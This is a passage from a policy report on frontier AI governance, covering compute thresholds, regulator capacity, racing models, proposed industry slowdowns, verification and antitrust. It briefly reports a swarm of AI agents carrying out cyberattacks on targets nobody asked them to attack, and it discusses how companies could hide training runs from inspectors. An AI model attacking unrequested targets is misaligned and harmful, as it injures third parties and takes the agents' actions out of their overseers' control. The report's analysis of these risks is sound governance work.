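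A compute threshold can also become outdated before a law takes effect. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 11-fold in that time, leaving any threshold in the bill that much farther behind the frontier.

The July bill would have created a public federal registry of large frontier developers and required them to disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. This would have improved the counts, because analysts would no longer have had to guess which covered companies had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. They would still have had to guess about start-ups without revenue and developers abroad.

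### Whether regulators can keep up

How many developers a law should cover depends on what the regulator has to do for each one. If the regulator reads each company's safety framework, covering five developers means reading five frameworks. If it also tests models, it has to test each one separately, and the leading developers have each produced nearly three large models a year.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows why the difference matters in its discussion of a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model's release, and the developer could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test every frontier model on time.

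If CAISI could test 20 models a year, then on Kumar and Manning's forecast it could test all the new models within one order of magnitude of the frontier in 2028, but only about 40% of the new models above 10^25 FLOP. Most models covered by the broader rule would pass the deadline untested, so a law that covers more models can weaken checks on the most important ones unless CAISI chooses carefully which to test.

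The workload would probably exceed these forecasts. Epoch AI warns that a law may count every deployed variant of a model separately, which its own forecast does not do. SB 53, for example, requires a new transparency report for any "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Developers now release several versions of a model within months, so one training run can lead to several reports.

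Governments can reduce the burden by making the duties lighter or giving the work to someone else. The American Enterprise Institute favours starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Covering a few developers too many does little harm if each only has to publish a report, but much more if each needs a licence.

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent verification organisations to examine developers. The number of inspectors could then grow with the number of developers, but the organisations might be lenient with companies they depend on for business. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had Congress's auditors report every year on whether the organisations were still independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

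### Developers beyond a law's reach

Three of the 12 developers on the mid-2025 list are Chinese, one is Saudi and one is French. American and European laws can apply to them when they sell models to American or European customers. Those laws have little power over a company that trains and uses a model entirely in its own country, even if the model could help someone attack computers abroad.

Strict rules may also push some companies beyond the law's reach. Kumar and Manning suggest that compute thresholds could make a market less attractive, so that developers release fewer covered models there. The official count of covered models would then fall while the number worldwide stayed the same.

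Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's parameters, people in California or Europe can run it without any contract with the developer. A regulator could fine the developer if it had local offices or income, but couldn't recall the copies. Regulators can more easily enforce rules against a local company that modifies the model and sells access to it. SB 53 mostly doesn't cover such companies, because they haven't used 10^26 FLOP themselves. The EU's rules might, but they apply only to companies that offer the model to others, so they don't cover an attacker who runs a private copy.

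## How the number of rivals affects safety

The number of developers may also affect how carefully each one works, whatever the law requires. The usual worry is that developers will race, each skipping some safety work to finish first and prompting its rivals to skip more. In most mathematical models of such races, adding rivals makes a disaster more likely. But the leader's margin over the next developer can matter more than the number of developers behind it, and in one model two rivals are more dangerous than ten.

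### The basic racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on it. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

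A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, sets how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions improves a team's score by as much as the whole range of skill when μ = 1, but by only a fifth of that range when μ = 5.

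Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
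- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n.

The benefit and drawback of cutting corners balance when s = μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, teams choose s = 0.5 when there are two of them and s = 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The benefit is the same however many teams there are, but the drawback shrinks as teams are added. This is because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and then its own carelessness does no harm.

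If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the top team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. (In every case s stops at 1.) The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, with two teams first and five teams second:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 5 |
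|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0%, 60% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Only its own | 33%, 67% | 19%, 44% | 3.0%, 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42%, 67% | 23%, 45% | 10%, 22% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk whenever the risk is above zero. More knowledge raises the risk here, with one exception. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

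Going from two teams to five adds no risk if skill matters so much that nobody cuts corners. It reduces the risk when μ = 5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8.

An extra team also adds little risk to a race that is already crowded. With μ = 1, e = 1 and public capabilities, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%, but an eleventh raises it by less than one percentage point because disaster is already very likely.

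### Why the leader's margin matters

When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams, so the number of teams has no direct effect. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2. If the top two teams are exactly equal, they take no precautions, and adding more teams can't lower safety further. Extra teams raise the average risk in the table only because a random newcomer may land near the top. The average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the range of skill and n is the number of teams. This gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

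At the growth rates used earlier, an order of magnitude of training compute equals about ten months of progress in ability. A leader that far ahead could spend three months on extra testing and still release first. Grok 4 is 0.27 orders of magnitude behind GPT-6 Astra, a gap of less than three months. The race is even closer in ability, since the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead on Epoch AI's index. If the model is right, removing the developers in fourth and fifth place would not slow down the top two.

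The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where e is the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 50. In most cases, the more decisive the race, the higher the risk, because cutting a corner is more likely to bring victory. As m approaches zero, nobody has a reason to cut corners.

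Decisiveness also affects whether developers should reveal their progress. Rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, when a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Scores on AI tests suggest that luck plays a large part. Based on figures from Mertens and colleagues, a model with about a third of another's compute still has a 29% chance of outscoring it. But if most customers switch to whichever model is slightly better, even a small lead in scores could decide which developer gets the money.

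A close race can be safer than a wide gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either deploy a crude version of a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but one that is moderately behind may gamble on the crude version because it would lose by waiting. If enmity is high and the crude version works fairly well, the risk falls when that state catches up. In the model with three states, a lone leader is safest when enmity is low or crude versions work poorly, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and crude versions work well. In intermediate cases, two leaders and one follower can be safest.

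Evenly matched firms don't necessarily race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two tied firms both pause unless their AI is too far beyond what they can make safe, in which case they race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop.

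### When two rivals are worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about numbers. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, which makes the technology more powerful. There is an unknown danger point, and if any player passes it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and a parameter α sets how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. In Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe in the least reckless equilibrium is

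1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

where N is the number of players and π is the value of the prize as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose that a small advantage nearly decides the contest (α = 30) and that players fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want the prize (π = 0.1). The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A single developer has nobody to beat and so takes no risk.

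In Polborn's model, players suffer from their own recklessness whether they win or lose, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model a loser's recklessness is harmless. As the number of players in Polborn's model grows, a little extra recklessness becomes less likely to win the prize but stays just as likely to kill the player who chose it. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a developer in fifth place could cause a catastrophe, since that would give it a selfish reason to be careful.

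Polborn assumes that all players share the same danger point, so ten equally reckless players are no more dangerous than one. This makes large groups look safer than they may be. If each developer's system could fail in its own way, every additional developer would add another chance of disaster. Polborn's result also concerns only the least reckless equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, and a large group might find it harder to avoid.

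In a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which more rivals mean more danger. They divide a fixed stock of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would also hit any firm that stayed out, so each firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a related argument, that a catastrophe shared by everyone cancels out when each player compares its options, so making it worse would not deter anyone.

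The model assumes a fixed stock of resources, which is questionable for AI. A start-up that rents chips a leader would otherwise have used divides the existing stock, but a company that builds its own data centre adds to it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model also implies that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals will slow down too, which is relevant to the 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown.

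### The unilateralist's curse

Someone can take a harmful step even when nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the parameters of a dangerous AI model. Even if every member wants what is best for the world, each misjudges the step's value to some degree, and the one that overestimates it the most goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

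If each of n developers independently takes a harmful step with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of taking the step, the chance that at least one does is 23% for five developers, 54% for 15 and 92% for 50. Extra years have the same effect as extra developers. If five developers each have a 5% chance every year, the chance over three years is also 54%.

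The n in this formula includes everyone who could take the step before defences are ready. Some of them may be far from the compute frontier, since followers can match a new ability in less than a year.

Developers don't decide independently, because they read the same research and watch each other's releases. If they all made identical judgements, the chance that at least one takes the step would stay at 5% however many there were. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all follow one shared judgement, and that otherwise they decide independently. That chance is then 14% for five developers, 29% for 15 and 49% for 50. Correlation makes the number of developers matter less, but when one makes a mistake, the others are more likely to make it too.

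Differences between developers matter little if the average stays the same. Four developers at 1% and one at 21% also average 5%, and they give a 24% chance instead of 23%. The total depends more on how careful the new developers are than on how many join. If ten developers with a 0.5% chance each join five with a 5% chance each, the total rises from 23% to 26%. If one reckless developer with a 30% chance joins the five instead, it rises to 46%. A regulator that only counts developers would miss this difference.

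A developer that knows about the curse can allow for it. If a company alone wants to release a model that its rivals would hold back, their reluctance is evidence that it has misjudged the danger. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each agent should be when the true values of an action and the errors in agents' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the action's value at 0.54 or more. With four, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, since those that know their own fallibility act conservatively. But this remedy works only for developers that put the common good first. A company that would profit from a release has a reason to go ahead even if it suspects it has misjudged the danger.

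### The case for several developers

By the same formula, a larger group can be safer. If a widely used training method has a hidden flaw and each developer has a 30% chance of noticing it, a single developer will probably miss it. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. Bostrom and colleagues cite a related result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If people are right more often than not and make independent errors, their average judgement improves as the group grows, even though the most extreme judgement gets worse. More developers therefore help when they can act on what most of them believe, but do harm when any one of them can go ahead alone. They also help less if they copy one another, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs may miss the same flaws.

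Having several developers also avoids a single point of failure. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a fault that shuts down its service. If the world relies on one developer, the chance of losing all service is 10%. With five developers whose faults are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.001%, although there is a 41% chance that at least one does. Five developers are therefore much safer than one if users can switch to another service, but more dangerous if a single failure is enough to cause a global disaster. Having several developers also makes it harder for one of them to misuse its power.

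Rivals can also compete on safety if customers will pay for it, but this competition is more likely to reduce harms to customers than harms to everyone else. A bank, for example, has good reason to choose a model that won't leak its data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

A new developer's effect on safety also depends on its goals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed project that put safety first could make the race safer, even though it would add a competitor.

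### Evidence from experiments, history and developers

Few experiments have tested these models on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. Each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied.

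People chose Unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had expected more caution at the higher risk. The rival's behaviour mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, seeing the other player choose Unsafe nearly doubled a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. The effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a careful rival, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play.

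Those games had two players, so they can't show the effect of adding more. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the game with up to five players, but the players were language models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the game. Adding players also lowers everyone's income in this version. When everyone plays safe, each player gains 1 point per round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 points in a five-player game. Even with human players, it would be hard to separate the effect of more rivals from that of lower income.

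Most historical races have been between two states. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had built 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore be enough to drive a race, and AI developers also have to guess at each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the first atomic bomb test, which went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. But Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, had surrendered two months earlier, so the race for the bomb can't fully explain the decision.

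There is very little evidence from AI developers on how the number of rivals affects safety. The number of developers near the compute frontier has stayed between about three and six since mid-2025, so nobody can compare how the same companies behave with few rivals and with many. Developers also publish no standard measure of safety work comparable to FLOP for compute.

OpenAI reportedly put its largest planned run on hold, and Anthropic waited two months before offering Mythos-class models to the public. These decisions suggest that developers can be careful even in a close race, although the basic racing model predicts no such restraint when competitors are evenly matched. However, a company can limit a model's release while its own researchers keep using it, so a delayed release is weak evidence that the company has slowed down.

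Other evidence fits the racing models better. Some company leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions of dollars on AI, a puzzle that UChicago Harris says the model from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues helps explain. But those leaders may believe that their own company will be more careful than its rivals. Kimi K3's safeguards failed in the simulated network attack, as one might expect if its developer was trying to catch up, but one model's test results can't show that competition was the cause.

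## Agreements among developers to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all said that AI development should slow down. Their companies include every developer known to be within a factor of ten of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. The group excludes Meta, which may also be that close, and all Chinese developers. The four companies can delay a dangerous ability only for about as long as developers outside the group need to catch up.

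### The statement and the essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow down the whole frontier. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines.

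Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

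His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, so it did not commit to any particular pace in the essay.

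The endorsements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

### What the companies have done since

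OpenAI said it would also admit outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic, and the White House Accord encourages all six companies that signed it to take similar steps.

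In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law on 30 November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' parameters against theft and improve its alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

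Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but it is short compared with the year or two he hopes to gain. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 20% in six weeks.

The 14-day wait is smaller still. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases,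 because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

OpenAI reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold because of its own safety rules, so the hold is weak evidence that an agreement among developers is working.

### Who would have to take part

Six developers have released models within 1.5 orders of magnitude of Astra: the four companies above, Meta and China's Zhipu. An agreement among the four would leave out only Meta and Zhipu of these six. Meta is already partly involved, since its chief AI scientist signed the July statement and the company signed the Accord.

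Counting by chips gives a longer list. About a dozen organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance, have enough chips for a training run a tenth of Astra's size, and some have enough for much larger runs. If the others stopped and Meta did not, Meta could complete a run of Astra's size in 100 days with about a quarter of the chips its frontier lab was using at the end of 2025.

Membership based on compute would also leave out some of the most capable Chinese developers. DeepSeek is far behind in compute, but in April it was only about eight months behind in ability. An agreement to delay a dangerous ability would have to cover DeepSeek, but an agreement about the largest training runs would not need to.

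The four companies could also help outsiders catch up by renting them chips. SpaceX rents chips to the start-up Reflection AI, and Google has a large cloud business. If a slowdown left some of the companies' chips idle, they could earn money by renting those chips to a developer that had not agreed to slow down. A serious agreement would need rules on renting out chips as well as on training.

### How fast outsiders would catch up

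Suppose the leaders' largest run grows by a factor g_L each year and an outsider's grows by g_F. The outsider draws level in compute after:

years = distance / log10(g_F / g_L)

If the leaders freeze their largest run, g_L is 1. An outsider one order of magnitude behind then draws level in 1.7 years if its runs grow fourfold a year, or 2.1 years if they grow threefold. If the leaders merely slow to twofold growth while the outsider grows fourfold, it takes 3.3 years. The table applies this to Astra's distance from the largest runs with known estimates:

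| Outsider | Distance (OOM) | Leaders freeze, outsider grows 4× | Leaders freeze, outsider grows 3× | Leaders grow 2×, outsider grows 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer with a tenth of the compute | 1.00 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Meta (Llama 4 Behemoth) | 1.26 | 2.1 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| Zhipu (GLM-4-Plus) | 1.42 | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 4.7 years |
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | 1.99 | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |

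These times assume steady growth. That is reasonable for a company that has to raise money and find chips for each larger run, but not for Meta, which could catch up in one run.

The calculation also leaves out improvements in training methods. If methods keep improving threefold a year, an outsider that starts with a tenth of the leaders' compute and grows it fourfold a year can match their current ability in about 11 months. But the leaders' models would also keep improving during a freeze. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, efficiency accounts for about 40% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Freezing the size of the largest training run would therefore slow progress by about 60%, or by less if the leaders moved their spare chips to research.

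The gap between developers could be larger than it looks if the leader has unreleased models. Suppose a leader had secretly trained a model with three times Astra's compute before the freeze. An outsider that appeared to be one order of magnitude behind, and whose compute grew fourfold a year, would then need 2.5 years to catch up instead of 1.7. The leader could also keep using that model for its own research while appearing to make no progress.

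The leaders' advantage in capability over developers outside the agreement limits how much delay the agreement can achieve. Suppose the leaders advance at a fraction f of their normal speed, while an outsider L months behind keeps its usual pace. The outsider catches up after L / (1 − f) months. With a lead of eight months, that takes eight months if the leaders stop and 16 if they go at half speed. In both cases, the leaders end up eight months behind where they would have been. A more gradual slowdown makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay.

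Amodei accepts this limit, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. But an eight-month lead is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. To gain that much time safely, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei supports export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China.

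The lead might also last longer than the formula implies, because Chinese developers that learn from American models might slow down too if those models stopped improving.

### How numbers affect verification

Each company in an agreement needs to know that the others are complying. Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Each company would need its own team of them, so an agreement among four companies would take four teams, and one among the dozen companies with enough chips for a near-frontier run would take 12. If the companies inspected one another directly, four companies would form 6 pairs and 12 would form 66, so a shared evaluator becomes more useful as the group grows.

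Inspectors could not detect a forbidden run just by measuring how many chips a company has or how much power it uses. A 100-day run of Astra's size would have taken about 16% of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a run a tenth as large would have taken under 2%. A company could hide either run among its experiments and its service to users. Inspectors would need to see records of what the chips were doing, and even then a company could train on rented chips it had not disclosed.

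A rule about research is harder to check than a limit on the size of a training run. To verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, evaluators would have to know whether any employee or AI agent had used the new model for research on its successor. They would also have to decide what counts as research. Fixing a bug in training software, for example, could speed up development of the next model without being a research project.

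Finding a violation is also of limited use if it has no consequences. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing can report a broken promise but cannot make a company stop training. Publicity might restrain a company that cares about its reputation with customers and staff, but probably not one that expects to win the race.

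### Why a small agreement looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1. They argue that a coordinated slowdown lowers the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

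The plaintiffs have no leaked documents. They rely on the companies' own statements, and say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they use two of these statements. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs present the first as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and the second as a sign that they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

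The companies can reply that agreeing on a general direction is different from agreeing on terms. None of the public endorsements set a shared limit or date. But an agreement precise enough to slow anyone down would also give the plaintiffs much better evidence.

The antitrust problem is worse when there are few developers. If the only four companies with leading models agree to slow down, customers can't switch to a better model, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent. If 20 companies had models of similar quality, an agreement among four of them would do customers little harm, but it would also do little for safety.

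Senators had earlier sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an informal poll of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance. They suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law lets regulators weigh safety against lost competition, citing a case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that banning competitive bids protected safety.

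Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by acting alone or by following a law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so Anthropic's decision to delay its own model is much safer legally than a joint delay would be. A law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days would make a private agreement to wait unnecessary.

### The temptation to break an agreement

Racing models explain why a company might cut corners when its rivals do not. A textbook model of cartels shows how the number of members affects whether an agreement lasts. Suppose n equal companies share a market. One that secretly breaks the agreement takes the whole market until the others notice, and after that competition wipes out everyone's profits. Keeping the agreement pays if:

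weight on profits after detection ≥ 1 − 1/n

For the agreement to hold, each company must value a dollar earned after the others would have noticed cheating at no less than 75 cents today if there are four companies, and 92 cents if there are 12. The threshold is higher for a larger group because each member gives up a smaller share by cheating.

Whether an agreement holds also depends on how quickly the other companies detect cheating. If the race moves so quickly that companies value a dollar in a year's time at 50 cents today, a four-company agreement holds if cheating is discovered within five months, while a 12-company agreement requires discovery within about six and a half weeks. A secret 100-day training run discovered only when it ended would therefore be caught in time to sustain the four-company agreement, but not the 12-company one.

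The model may overstate how well an agreement would hold, because it assumes that the other developers can respond once they notice cheating. They may not be able to if the cheater's AI is by then improving itself rapidly. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies care only about profit, while a company that fears a catastrophe has another reason to keep its word.

### Would a freeze entrench the leaders?

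According to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics say a slowdown could consolidate the largest companies' power just as others are trying to catch up. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose the industry's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was just another attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

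How far the objection holds depends on the kind of limit:

- With a ceiling on the size of training runs, outsiders can keep growing until they reach it, so the leaders lose their advantage in compute.
- With a limit on growth, such as allowing every developer to double its largest run each year, the distances never change. Zhipu would stay 1.42 orders of magnitude behind for as long as the rule lasted.
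- With a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, only the leaders have to wait, so the rule helps their rivals.

A growth limit is therefore the kind of limit most open to the charge that it entrenches the leaders. Even a ceiling would leave them some advantages, because they could put the money they saved on training into attracting customers and buying chips. They would then be well placed to pull ahead again when the ceiling was lifted.

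Defenders of a ceiling can truthfully tell critics that it lets competitors catch up. But each competitor that catches up can also build the most powerful models, so the agreement has to include that company too. The more the ceiling helps competitors, the sooner it stops working unless they join.

The companies' behaviour since September is some evidence against the accusation about their motives. Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model, and OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, saying it had too much safety work to do. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they follow the rules. A company seeking protection from competition might still favour strict laws, though, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.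 Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay and the 14-day wait, so investors do not seem to have expected either to cost it much.

### International proposals

Amodei describes several possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

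It helps that so few countries are involved. All six developers within 1.5 orders of magnitude of Astra are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all the relevant companies. The governments would not face the antitrust problem that private companies do. They have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But in September, Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change in attitude in China's AI industry.

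Large data centres are also few and hard to hide, as the satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site shows. Inspectors could start with the handful of sites at least as large as Horinger, much as arms inspectors counted missile silos.

Counting data centres would miss a good deal, however. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that China's smuggled chips alone could support 16 near-frontier runs at once. Chinese companies rent even more capacity abroad. A developer could also spread one run over several sites. Counting data centres would work best for enforcing a ceiling on the very largest runs. It would do little to enforce Amodei's speed limit, because a laboratory can use AI to improve AI without building anything visible by satellite.

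## Concentration of power when few can train

A small group of developers is easier to regulate and bring into an agreement, but its members gain power over everyone who can't train a comparable model. They may be able to raise prices, and a few insiders might use one company's AI to take over a government. Countries that rely on their models can suddenly lose access. A larger group would weaken these powers, but more developers would have models with dangerous abilities.

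### Why the market might support only a few developers

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and answering one more question costs very little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that the developer with the most users therefore has the lowest cost per user. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

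These costs limit how many developers can survive:

number of developers ≤ industry's yearly profit before research and training / yearly cost of keeping up

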